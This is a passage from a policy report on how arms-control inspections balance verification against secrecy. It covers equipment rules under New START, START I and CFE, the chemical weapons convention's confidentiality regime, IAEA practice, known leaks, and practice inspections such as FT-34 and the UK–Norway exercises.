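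The inspecting side had to follow a procedure even to replace a calculator. If the new one was identical, it only had to be listed when the inspection was announced. A different model with corresponding characteristics needed agreement through diplomatic channels, and anything with a new purpose went to the Commission. These rules made it hard to introduce a better instrument, whether secretly or openly.

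START I had separate equipment lists for each side and each kind of visit. The U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives these lists in detail, including items as small as lens tissue. At exhibitions, where one side displayed a missile or bomber so that the other could learn its features, American inspectors could bring micrometer calipers, magnifying glasses and three log books. For warhead counts, their list included short measuring tapes and neutron detectors but no camera. The Soviet list for warhead counts included a curvometer, which measures distances along winding lines on a map.

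The most generous equipment list was for engineers surveying a site where monitors would later live. The Americans could bring two portable computers, a copier, a fax machine and video cameras. Matching the equipment to the task limits what each visit can reveal, but it works only if the two sides know years in advance what inspectors will need.

### When the inspected state supplies the instrument

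A government that distrusts foreign electronics can insist on providing its own. Under New START, the inspected country supplied the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm they were at the right missile silo. Silos look alike, so without the receivers an escort who wanted to hide extra warheads could have driven the team to a different silo from the one it had chosen.

The inspectors had to be able to trust a receiver that belonged to the other side. Near each relevant point of entry, the two governments exchanged the coordinates of four reference points. Before leaving for the base, the team could test two receivers at two of these points, one chosen by the escort and the other by an inspector. The readings had to match the agreed coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a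 container. The escort carried it to the silo, where the team checked the seal.

The test was imprecise. If the governments had exchanged a silo's position only to the nearest minute, a reading could be almost two kilometres out and still count as a match. Under the treaty, a reading also counted if it matched both the right silo and a neighbouring one.

Radiation detectors raised the same problem of trust, and either side could end up supplying them. A missile's front section can carry objects that aren't warheads, and an escort could try to pass off a covered warhead as one of these. The detectors, which measured neutrons, were used only to test an escort's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

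Before the first use, the side supplying the detectors had to let the other side buy or examine one of each model, and the other side had 30 days to accept or refuse. The supplier then brought up to three sets to the point of entry, where the other side could partly dismantle them before they went into tamper-proof containers. Inspectors later chose which set to use. A side that had rigged one of three sets couldn't be sure the inspectors would choose it, but this protection was lost if the supplier brought only one set, as the treaty allowed.

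The measurement itself revealed very little. The escort first measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 metres from the missile. If the average was B counts, the threshold was B + 4√B. With a background of 225 counts, for example, the threshold was 225 + 60 = 285. The escort then measured the object twice at a point the inspectors chose, and if the average was no higher than the threshold, the object counted as non-nuclear. Random variation would push a non-nuclear object over the threshold about once in 30,000 tests.

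The escort could also place shields between the detector and the real warheads to block their neutrons. Inspectors saw a number, but they could learn from it only whether one declared object emitted noticeably more neutrons than its surroundings. This procedure comes close to an information barrier without a complicated machine that both sides would have to trust.

### Who holds the camera?

Under both the chemical convention and New START, the inspected side takes the photographs and the inspectors can reject a bad one. The chemical convention requires equipment for making instant prints, so that inspectors can compare the picture with the object while standing next to it. That purpose is still sound, although the requirement now looks dated.

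START I let inspectors bring their own cameras and film, although an escort had to take the picture. Under New START the inspected side both supplied the camera and took the picture, probably because a digital camera can conceal much more than a film camera. To protect the inspectors, the camera had to be a commercially available model with at least ten megapixels. Inspectors received colour prints, but the procedure didn't include handing over the digital file, which an analyst could have enlarged to look for details in the background. The object had to fill at least 80 percent of the picture's height or width, which made it easier to examine and kept much of the base out of the frame.

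The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other conventional weapons, was far more permissive. Russia withdrew from it in 2023. Inspectors could bring their own still and video cameras and photograph the weapons they had come to count, provided they told the escort first. They needed the escort's approval to photograph "sensitive points" and the inside of most buildings, and the inspected state could cover sensitive equipment.

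The rules differ partly because the outside of an ordinary tank reveals less than the front of an open missile. Geography may also have made the rule easier for Washington to accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the United States had no territory in the area the treaty covered. Foreign inspectors could therefore photograph American forces in Europe but not bases in the United States.

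The CFE approach lets inspectors take their own pictures, so they can record more in less time and may later notice something they missed on the day. But the escort has to spot every secret in the background before an inspector takes a picture. When the escort takes the pictures, the state controls each image, but the inspectors work more slowly and are less likely to find something they weren't looking for.

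### Notebooks and laptops

The chemical convention protects an inspector's papers from search but entitles the inspected state to copies of the information gathered about its facility (paragraph 50), so the two rules conflict when that information is in the inspector's notebook.

Suppose an inspector writes that a reactor holds 400 litres, that the operator seemed nervous and that she should look at the storage tanks tomorrow. The volume is clearly information about the facility, so the state can have a copy. The other two notes are harder to classify. If she has to hand them over, the state learns which employee to silence and which tanks to clean. If she may keep private notes, she can also hide a company's recipe among them. The Verification Annex doesn't say how to distinguish private notes from information about the facility, and nobody at the gate may open her notebook to check what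 it contains.

A state that suspects an inspector of abusing this protection can raise the matter with the OPCW's Director-General, and the state and the Director-General then consult to decide whether the inspector did so (paragraph 13). In a challenge inspection, even the observer sent by the accusing state gets the same protection for his papers. The convention also protects the inspectors' samples and approved equipment, but not any samples or equipment the observer carries (paragraph 15).

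OPCW inspectors also work on laptops. The British guide tells companies to provide a lockable room for the team's computers and printers, with a shredder nearby. The inspectors lock and seal the room whenever they leave it, so that the company can't read their notes and no one else can see the company's documents. The guide also calls for a fax line so the team can send a report to The Hague every evening.

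START I gave inspectors' papers and correspondence the same protection as a diplomat's, according to the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. But before surveyors used their fax machine, the inspected side could examine the message to make sure it contained no images unrelated to the survey. The machine stayed in secure storage that neither side could open alone.

New START was stricter with personal electronics, such as an inspector's own phone or computer. Inspectors needed the inspected side's agreement to use such a device anywhere in the country. Officials examined the device at the point of entry each time, until both sides were satisfied that nobody could use it for purposes inconsistent with the treaty. The inspected side could impound any device it had doubts about. Inspectors could never use the device at the inspection site, where the escort kept control of it.

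It makes sense to restrict phones more tightly than notebooks, because a phone can copy thousands of pages in minutes, far more than an inspector could write by hand in a day, and at an AI facility the secret may itself be a file. CFE inspectors could use laptops and dictaphones on site, which suited a treaty whose main secrets weren't on paper. Neither of the IAEA's model texts has a rule about notebooks or laptops, but Article 14 of the Additional Protocol requires states to protect inspectors' free communication with headquarters, with due regard for commercially sensitive information.

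Under New START's Protocol, an inspector and an escort also signed each measurement as soon as the team had taken it, and the signed figures went into the report. The inspected side then knew exactly which numbers the team had recorded and couldn't later claim that an inspector had invented one. The CFE Treaty had a similar rule. Joint signing works well for lengths and counts, but not for suspicions, which an inspector would be unwise to reveal to the escort.

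### Samples and company records

If OPCW inspectors decide that a chemical sample needs analysis away from the site, at least two laboratories designated by the organisation must examine it. Section 6724 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the transfer of samples taken in the United States to any laboratory outside the country, without exception. The OPCW can therefore follow both rules only by using two designated laboratories in the United States. The owner or operator of the plant decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else present will take the sample.

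The restriction protects chemical companies, because a foreign laboratory could learn a valuable recipe from a few millilitres and the company might never find out. But it would seriously weaken inspections if other countries copied it. A government that had broken the convention could insist that the evidence be analysed by laboratories it could influence, and off-site analysis would be impossible in a country with no designated laboratory.

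Under a second American rule, *Samples* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the company may give the sample to the leader of the American host team, who releases it to the inspectors. The analysis may then be restricted to whether the sample contains chemicals on the convention's three lists or their breakdown products, so inspectors can learn that there is no listed nerve agent without learning what the company is making.

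Such a test will miss an unlisted weapon. The convention's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons whether or not they are listed, so a company or government could pass a restricted test while breaking the treaty.

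IAEA inspectors need to know how much nuclear material a plant has and whether anyone has handled undeclared material. For accounting, the operator takes samples while inspectors watch and obtain duplicates. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also collect environmental samples, such as by wiping a cloth across a surface. A few particles of dust can show how far someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier. Before an inspection, a state would find it much harder to remove all the dust than to cover a machine.

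American law restricts access to company records less strictly than it restricts samples. Inspections may not cover financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data, or most sales data, "unless required by the Convention". That exception matters because paragraph 47 gives inspectors the right to examine any records they consider relevant to their mission. The law also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors. Companies would cooperate less if an arms control inspection could lead to a fine for something like a leaking drum.

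### A canister that seems too long

An invented case shows how New START's rules on measurements, questions and photographs worked together. American inspectors at a Russian base are checking a missile in its launch canister. Russia has declared the canister to be 22.0 metres long. The inspectors measure it twice, as the treaty requires, and get 22.8 and 23.0 metres, for an average of 22.9. The difference of 0.9 metres is more than the 3 percent, or 0.66 metres, that the treaty allows, so the canister might hold a new type of missile.

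An inspector and an escort sign the measurements. When the team leader asks for an explanation, the escort says that the ring at one end is a "protruding element", which the treaty excludes from the length, and that the canister measures 22.1 metres without it. The inspectors think the ring is part of the canister.

The inspectors ask for a photograph. The two sides use the camera's screen to agree on the angle, and the escort stands a measuring stick against the canister to show scale. The escort takes the picture from a tripod level with the canister and prints it in colour. Once the inspectors confirm the print is sharp enough, the escort makes two more for the report. The team leader and an escort sign each one, under a caption in English and Russian.

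The inspection then continues. The inspectors leave the base with the report, the signed measurements, the photographs and a record of the disagreement. The United States now has the evidence it needs about one metal ring, and Russia knows exactly which images the Americans have. In Washington, specialists can compare the photographs of the ring with those from an earlier exhibition of the same missile. If they still think the canister is too long, their government can raise the issue in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

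The chemical convention handles such questions in much the same way, with two useful additions. If a doubt remains, the team must notify the Technical Secretariat immediately, before writing its report, so that experts in The Hague may be able to suggest another check while the inspectors are still at the plant. The inspectors then describe the unresolved question in their report, with any explanations and photographs that bear on it. The Director-General must ask the state to resolve the question and, if that fails, inform the Executive Council without delay.

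### Who writes the report, and who sees it first?

The inspected state sees the OPCW's final report before the Director-General does and can add comments, but it has no right to change the text. An inspector who disagrees with colleagues can have their own observations attached.

The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. This protects secrets such as a recipe that breaks no rule, but it leaves little room for a well-founded suspicion. The confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention also require the Technical Secretariat, if necessary, to process the information into less sensitive forms before sending it to anyone outside the Secretariat, including the member states on the Executive Council. For particular plants, the OPCW and the state can agree in advance on how to store confidential information at the site, so that it never has to go to The Hague.

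Under New START, the inspection team leader and an escort signed two originals of the inspection report. Each side kept one, so neither government could alter the record without the other noticing. The arrangement also discouraged inspectors from writing down speculation, because the other side would read it the same day. It did not limit what inspectors told their own government when they got home.

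The IAEA writes its inspection reports without the inspected state's participation. Under INFCIRC/153, it informs the state of the results at agreed intervals and of the conclusions it has drawn. Under the Additional Protocol, it has 60 days to tell the state which activities it carried out under the protocol. If it had raised a question, it must report the answer within 30 days of establishing it. Neither document entitles the state to correct a draft or countersign a report. An inspector can therefore record a suspicion without alerting those suspected, but the state can't be sure which details of its plants are in the IAEA's files.

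## What stops inspectors from revealing secrets afterwards?

Inspectors still remember what they saw after they hand over their samples and sign the report. From then on, the inspected state depends on their promise to keep quiet and on someone's willingness to punish them if they break it.

### New START: silence in public only

Under New START, each government had to ensure that its inspectors did not publicly disclose what they had learned. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, an inspector could disclose this information only with her own government's express consent, which required the inspected side's agreement. A Russian who wanted to describe an American base in her memoirs would have needed permission from both governments, even after she stopped being an inspector. Journalists could cover an inspection team only at the point of entry.

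The rule covered only public disclosure, so inspectors could still report everything to their own government. It helped keep details of missile bases from other countries and stopped either side from embarrassing the other in the newspapers. It is unclear whether the rule still applies now that the treaty has expired, in February 2026, though each country's secrecy laws probably still bind its former inspectors.

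### The OPCW: levels, logs and signatures

OPCW inspectors may not tell even their own governments what they have learned. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) forbids OPCW staff to pass information about a member state's activities to "any State, organization or person" outside the Technical Secretariat. Staff must also protect confidential information indefinitely after they leave.

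A detailed policy, which the OPCW (2017) last revised that year, sorts confidential information into three levels.

| Level | Harm that disclosure could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished information about production processes |
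| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site photographs, process diagrams, customer lists |

The state that supplies the information chooses its classification level, and the Secretariat needs the state's written consent to lower it. An inspector who sees something sensitive that nobody has labelled must treat it as Highly Protected.

A document's classification level determines how staff store and copy it. For example, employees normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document. Access is on a "need to know" basis, meaning that readers must need the information for their work. The Secretariat logs who has had access and when.

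The policy's definition of information covers what inspectors remember, because it includes anything a person learns through the senses or just by being at the site. An inspector who notices a secret unrelated to chemical weapons is not allowed to write it down or mention it, even to her teammates. The state can ask inspectors to change clothes or leave personal belongings outside so that they don't carry away revealing traces of chemicals, but this doesn't stop them from remembering what they learned.

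The policy also partly settles the conflict over inspectors' notebooks. Inspectors may not take information off the site without the state's consent if the state considers it confidential and has not received a copy. This formally favours the state, although the state still can't check the notebooks.

Each employee signs a standard secrecy agreement with the Secretariat (OPCW, 2015). It covers their employment and the five years afterwards. The Annex's ban on disclosure has no end date, so employees must still keep secrets after the five years. The five-year limit may still matter, because a signed agreement could be easier to use in court than a general treaty duty.

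These rules bind the Secretariat's staff, but much of the information also goes to member governments. The Secretariat routinely sends them the data they need to check that other states are complying, whatever the data's classification level. Each government must protect what it receives and, if asked, name the people who have seen it. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state is also responsible for its observer. It must make sure it can punish the observer for a leak, even though it may benefit from the leak itself.

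### The IAEA: similar duties, no tribunal

IAEA staff have similar duties. An early IAEA safeguards document let staff share confidential information only with the Director General and colleagues he had authorised. The current staff rules appear in a letter from Iran's ambassador, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Staff may not give unpublished information to any person or government, except as part of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They may not use it for private advantage, and these obligations continue after they leave. When they leave, they must confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

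In 1997, while governments were negotiating the Additional Protocol, the Board endorsed a fuller set of rules for protecting safeguards information. A state can ask the IAEA to classify a document as confidential, and the IAEA then can't declassify it without the state's consent. But the IAEA has no equivalent of the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, which deals with disputes over leaks. In its letter, Iran asked the IAEA to consider creating one.

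### Who checks the inspectors?

Neither the Confidentiality Annex nor the OPCW's policy requires background checks on recruits. The Annex requires the organisation to take "the necessary measures" to ensure that staff meet the highest standards of integrity, but does not specify them. Employees receive a "clearance" before they see confidential files, but this is only permission to use the files for their work. The IAEA rules that Iran quotes likewise cover staff conduct rather than selection.

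Both organisations can check references and qualifications like any employer, but they have no police or intelligence files, so they would have to ask a government for help. If a government's intelligence service had planted a candidate, that government would know the most about her and have the strongest reason to lie.

Member states therefore have to do the more serious vetting, when they receive the names of proposed inspectors. The OPCW also has to tell states about staff who never travel. The Secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before an analyst in The Hague gets access to confidential information about it. The Annex doesn't expressly let the state refuse the analyst, though the state could presumably complain to the Director-General.

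Many governments can check the same inspector, and one may find something that the others miss. But a state that knows an inspector is a spy can reject her without saying why, and the OPCW may keep sending her to other countries.

The OPCW normally employs people for no more than seven years, which limits how many sites each person gets to know. But someone who joins at 35 must leave by 42, and her secrecy agreement ends when she is 47, perhaps twenty years before she retires. Her most likely employers are chemical companies, laboratories and her own government, all of which could use what she knows. The IAEA has kept some people much longer. Olli Heinonen, who rose to head its inspections, left in 2010 after 27 years. Staff who stay longer have more to lose from a leak, but they also learn more.

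### What can a state do about a leak?

Suppose a Brazilian inspector visits a German chemical plant and later leaves the OPCW and goes home. Two years after that, a competitor starts using the German company's process, and Germany accuses her of selling it.

The Director-General must investigate any such accusation from a member state. Under the OPCW's policy, he first decides whether there is enough evidence to pursue the case. If there is, he tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, and he may interview staff and consult the company. He should report on progress if the investigation takes more than three months. The people and states directly involved receive the full report, while other member states can ask for a version without the confidential details.

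The first difficulty would be proving that the inspector had revealed the secret. If she took a document, the Secretariat's logs might show that she had used it. But if she only remembered the process, the competitor could say that its own chemists had worked it out.

If the Director-General found against a former inspector, he could reprimand her in writing, bar her from working for the OPCW again or take away financial entitlements, such as those in its provident fund for staff savings. But the seven-year limit already makes her unlikely to return, and a competitor could easily pay her more than she would lose. Sanctions are stronger against current employees, whom the Director-General can suspend during the investigation and then discipline.

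A criminal trial would be a stronger threat, but immunity can prevent one. OPCW inspectors have much of a diplomat's immunity while on a mission, and they keep it afterwards for official acts. The Director-General can waive it after a serious breach, if the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak has caused damage. The person concerned may be able to appeal.

In this example, immunity might not apply, because selling a company's process after leaving the OPCW is hardly an official act. Germany would still have to get her into a German court, and Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing native-born citizens. Brazil could prosecute her itself, but the policy requires member states to take legal action only "to the extent possible". If she moved to a country that hasn't joined the convention, the Director-General could ask the Executive Council for authority to encourage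 that country to act.

The German company could not hold the OPCW responsible either, because the Confidentiality Annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. If Germany was dissatisfied with the investigation, it could take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission has twenty members, four from each of the convention's five regions. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. The Commission's rules of procedure provide for a statement of claim, a defence and mediation. If mediation fails, the Commission writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to accept one.

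The IAEA's Director General can also waive staff immunity, under an agreement on privileges and immunities that *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) includes among the basic safeguards documents. New START relied on diplomatic law, so that decision belonged to the inspector's own government. The government would have been very unlikely to waive immunity for an inspector who had spied on its behalf.

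### Known leaks and break-ins

The best-known leak by OPCW staff exposed an internal dispute rather than an industrial secret. In March 2019 the organisation found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma a year earlier. Two months later, an internal assessment doubting part of this account appeared online. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. He rejected their claim to be whistleblowers, while they maintained that the OPCW had suppressed evidence.

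The case shows a drawback of strict secrecy. The rules that protect a company's recipe also forbid an inspector to tell the public that she thinks her organisation has reached the wrong conclusion. The case is much weaker evidence about how well the OPCW protects industrial secrets. The Director-General must report breaches to the member states every year, but can report only those that somebody notices.

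Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the organisation's headquarters with hacking equipment in their hired car. The OPCW was then examining the poison used on Sergei Skripal, an attack Britain blamed on Russia. The officers also planned to visit a Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW. The Dutch expelled them, and the United States charged them that October, when they were out of its reach. Secrecy agreements and designation could not have stopped them, because they did not need an inspector's help.

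The IAEA's most damaging known breach of confidentiality may be one that helped a state under inspection. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for inspectors. If the report is right, Iran could read inspectors' questions in advance while it was under investigation. The documents were in an archive that Israeli agents stole in Tehran in 2018. Iran rejected the accusation, and it is still not publicly known how the documents left the Agency.

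Iran has complained for two decades that the leaks harm it. In September 2005 it asked the IAEA to protect its information better because its nuclear sites were under threat of armed attack. In its 2021 letter, Iran asked the Agency to investigate Heinonen, who had often commented on Iran's programme since leaving, but it did not identify any secret he had revealed. In September 2026, after the bombing of its plants, Iran said that earlier breaches of confidentiality had exposed information later used for sabotage (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). Detailed reports could certainly help a saboteur, but Israel also had its own sources inside Iran, as the theft of the archive showed.

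Much of Iran's complaint is about governments rather than inspectors. Its ambassador said that reports to the Board reach the media before the Agency declassifies them (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). By Iran's count, more than a thousand people, including some who have left their countries' missions in Vienna, can read the reports on the Agency's website for member states.

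Iran wants the Agency to put less detail in these reports and to publish them only with Iran's consent. Its legal argument about publication is reasonable, because its safeguards agreement allows the Board to publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states concerned agree. Its objection to detail is weaker, because the same article lets the Board receive specific information that it needs, and a Board worried about a bomb needs to know how much enriched uranium Iran has. A veto over publication would also let a government that had broken its agreement keep the evidence from the public.

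## Have uncleared foreign inspectors entered secret sites without learning the secrets?

Under New START, Russian and American officials entered each other's nuclear bases hundreds of times and counted the warheads on missiles. Neither government seems to have said publicly that the other's inspectors learned how its warheads work. Governments have also run exercises at more sensitive sites, such as the plants that build and dismantle warheads, to see what a visitor could learn. These exercises are harder to interpret because the inspectors were often the host's own citizens or the secrets were invented.

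### An American test with little hidden

In 1967 the US government wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn if they watched Americans dismantle nuclear weapons. It held a four-month trial, Field Test FT-34, at four of its weapons plants. Americans, nearly all of them serving officers, played the 26 Soviet inspectors. The plants presented 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, according to VERTIC (2018), a London organisation that studies treaty verification. The inspectors had to say which weapons were real and record every classified detail they noticed. Staff screened off unrelated areas but did not try to hide secrets in the operations under inspection.

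The inspectors worked at four levels of access. The table shows how many classified items each level exposed over the whole test and how often the inspectors correctly told real weapons from fakes.

| What inspectors could do with a weapon | Classified items exposed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 41 | 68% |
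| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 75% |
| Also examine X-ray plates | 112 | 80% |

The second level improved the inspectors' accuracy by 20 percentage points and exposed seven more secrets. X-rays improved accuracy by another five points but exposed another 52 secrets. A government that knows this in advance can refuse the kinds of access that expose many secrets for little gain in accuracy, and still allow the others.

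At the lowest level, the inspectors were mostly guessing. An inspector who called every weapon real would have been right 56 percent of the time. Inspections at this level still exposed 34 classified items, 21 of them during plant tours, so covering only the weapons would not have protected all the secrets.

Teams of four noticed hardly any more secrets than teams of two. Cameras and other forms of access made a much bigger difference. The inspectors recorded only 56 percent of the classified items they were exposed to, because they lacked the training to recognise the rest. This suggests that a state could protect itself by admitting inspectors with less expertise, but a rival would want to send its best experts. The inspectors also noticed more as they gained experience, and an expert at home can study a photograph for details that the photographer missed.

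The test also showed that inspectors can miss most deceptions when they depend on the host's laboratory. The hosts rigged samples or instruments 187 times to misstate how much usable nuclear material the weapons had yielded. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, mostly because of faulty equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff. Three professional laboratory scientists, who did the analyses themselves, missed all twelve deceptions they faced. Host-supplied equipment may protect secrets, but inspectors can put little trust in its results unless they can also check the equipment.

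The test's final report concluded that a purpose-built plant with tight limits on access could protect almost all the classified information, but it predicted that inspectors would have "very low" confidence in what they saw there.

### British practice inspections

Two decades later, while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still under negotiation, Britain tested whether it could prove that its existing sites held no chemical weapons without revealing their other secrets. A defence minister told Parliament that the government had completed six practice challenge inspections in two years (Hansard (1990)).

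At first, the hosts made the inspectors argue for every bit of access. This frustrated the inspectors, and when they finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to Britain's delegation at the negotiations, describes what the British tried next in *Inspections on Request*.

At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the bunkers to enter, and some of those contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the sensitive parts, and checks on people going in and out made sure nobody was removing anything. The inspectors could then look for chemical weapons in the chosen bunkers without learning what the whole site held.

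The British used the same method at a site that designed and made components for nuclear weapons. They divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them. In each chosen zone, staff covered only objects too small to hide anything the treaty banned. Within the most sensitive zones, the inspectors could choose only some of the smaller areas.

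Cooper says that this stopped the inspectors from working out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material it handled. The result is encouraging because one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the visitor most likely to succeed. But Cooper worked for the government that had devised the method, and he gives no count of exposed secrets like the one from FT-34. These were also national exercises, so the inspectors had less reason than a spy to keep trying to work out what they had seen.

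Cooper also overstates how much the random choice proved. He argues that because the hosts could not predict which zones the inspectors would choose, the inspection practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. But random choice is much better at exposing a large stockpile spread over a site than at finding a single hidden cache. If a government had hidden weapons in one zone out of forty, inspectors who chose eight zones would have had only a 20 percent chance of finding them. If it had used ten zones, the chance would have been 92 percent.

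The method also depends on preparation. Cooper advises each site to decide beforehand on the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that it must hide. Staff should lock papers in safes, log off computers and turn off instrument displays. They should also watch what they say, which he thinks is the easiest precaution to overlook. American and British weapons officials later adopted similar aims for visits to nuclear sites, and added that hosts should stop visitors from taking physical samples. The FT-34 report had already warned that an inspector could pick up tiny samples without an escort noticing, and advised thorough cleaning before a visit.

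Other countries followed Britain's example. France began in June 1990 with an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that it needed more trials. Britain and Germany held two joint practice inspections and reported on them in 1991, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. American and Soviet negotiators reached preliminary agreement in August 1990 on how to conduct two trials, but there seems to be no comparable public account of what those inspectors could learn.

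Real inspections began after the convention came into force in 1997. By June 1999, OPCW inspectors had visited Britain 28 times, including 19 visits to current or former defence sites (Hansard (1999)). A minister said all the visits had been successful. These inspectors worked for an international body, so their record is more relevant than any exercise. However, the visits were routine inspections, and the minister did not say how secret the sites were or whether anything had leaked.

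### Visitors beside real warheads

In July 1989, five American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead. A private environmental group had organised the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The US government had discouraged the scientists from going because it did not want to owe the Soviets a similar visit.

The Americans placed their own detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead and ran it for about 20 minutes. The Soviets let them keep the full results, which confirmed that the warhead contained plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and suggested that some of the uranium had been used in a reactor. VERTIC reports that most analysts think the measurement revealed no sensitive details of the warhead's design. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, believed that the Soviets allowed only one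 reading because several readings from different distances could have revealed how the parts were arranged.

The visitors therefore learned some facts about a real warhead, but probably not the ones the Soviets most wanted to protect. The main reason seems to be the limit on measurements. Vetting can hardly explain it, since the scientists were experts from a rival country. The Soviet Union also arranged this single visit to prove a point in arms control talks, so it could choose the ship, the warhead and the conditions.

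Between 2002 and 2011, the United States and Britain held four major joint exercises in giving inspectors limited access to nuclear weapons plants, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which runs America's nuclear weapons complex. The first was at the plant in Burghfield where Britain assembles and dismantles warheads. Small disagreements initially turned into mistrust, and participants said the exercise had taken people "well outside their comfort zones", but the two teams eventually compromised.

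A 1958 agreement allows the two governments to exchange nuclear weapons secrets, so a safeguard could fail in these exercises without causing a leak. They could therefore test methods in working plants and, in separate measurement campaigns, on real warheads. But the exercises cannot show what would happen if the inspectors had no right to the secrets. The two governments still concluded that monitoring warheads without revealing their secrets is technically feasible, although many legal and security problems remain. Their last big exercise, in 2010 and 2011, also showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

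### Britain and Norway

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. Since 2007 the two countries have studied how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear-armed state had dismantled a warhead. Their main exercises used invented secrets. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and the weapons laboratory was an ordinary facility made to look like one.

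In the first two exercises, in 2008 and 2009, the countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and the British inspected. The Norwegian hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and gave them numbered notepads and pens. The hosts read the inspectors' notes before releasing them. Norwegian staff supplied the equipment for the secure area and were supposed to make all the measurements there while the inspectors watched.

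The hosts did not have enough people to do all this. Guards and technicians were unsure who was responsible for what, and at times the inspectors outnumbered them and could take measurements unsupervised. The two governments' report, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), suggests assigning some staff to watch the inspectors and others to help them with technical work. That would put more people in rooms where safety rules may already limit how many can enter.

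Even friendly inspectors tried to see more than they needed. The British asked to measure the weapon outside its container, arguing that this would prove they were measuring the right object. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The British later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape. Both motives could be genuine, so hosts find such requests hard to judge. The report also warns that individually harmless answers can together reveal a secret, and suggests that hosts agree to requests only "in principle" until they have seen all of the requests.

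The inspectors used an information barrier four times to check that the right radioactive material was in its container. By the end, they had high confidence that the object had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But the inspectors could not prove that the object had originally been a weapon, so an inspection can succeed even if the object is a fake. The hosts did not try to cheat in this exercise, so it did not test whether the inspectors' confidence would have been justified if they had.

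In 2010 the two countries made the exercise tougher and took roles closer to their real ones. Norwegians, some of them former OPCW inspectors, visited a low-security building on a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to wait for requests instead of offering help.

The British refused to provide maps or building plans and banned satellite positioning devices. Only four inspectors could enter at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The British justified these limits with safety rules, but they also wanted to make the visit easier to control. The two sides had not agreed on what counted as the facility. The Norwegians thought they had 75 minutes in the room with the weapon, but the British included the time spent changing into protective clothing.

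Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, and only one of them could approach the container, to check its seals. Security staff checked the inspectors' notes and gave them photocopies of the cleared parts. The Norwegians could choose seals at random from the British supply and take some away to test. But both sides lost sight of the remaining seals at times before staff fitted them to the container, which weakened the safeguard.

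The inspectors completed the visit but had little confidence in the result, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). They had seen too little of the building to work out how someone might have smuggled material out. The strict rules protected the invented secrets but prevented the visit from achieving much of its purpose. The planners had expected this, so the result is weak evidence of how a real host would behave, but a nervous government could easily adopt the same rules.

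In a later review of its work, the UK-Norway Initiative (2015) concluded that foreigners can enter sensitive nuclear sites without endangering national security. That is plausible, but the exercises offer only limited support for it. The building used in the 2010 exercise was on a real weapons site but had nothing to do with dismantling warheads, and the Norwegians had not been told to steal anything. The exercises are better evidence of practical problems, such as too few escorts and badly defined terms, than of whether a determined spy would fail.

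The review also notes that a government may be able to reveal some details of how it guards a site and then change its security arrangements to compensate. It cannot do the same after revealing a warhead design, because replacing a warhead costs much more than changing a guard schedule.

### Counting real missiles

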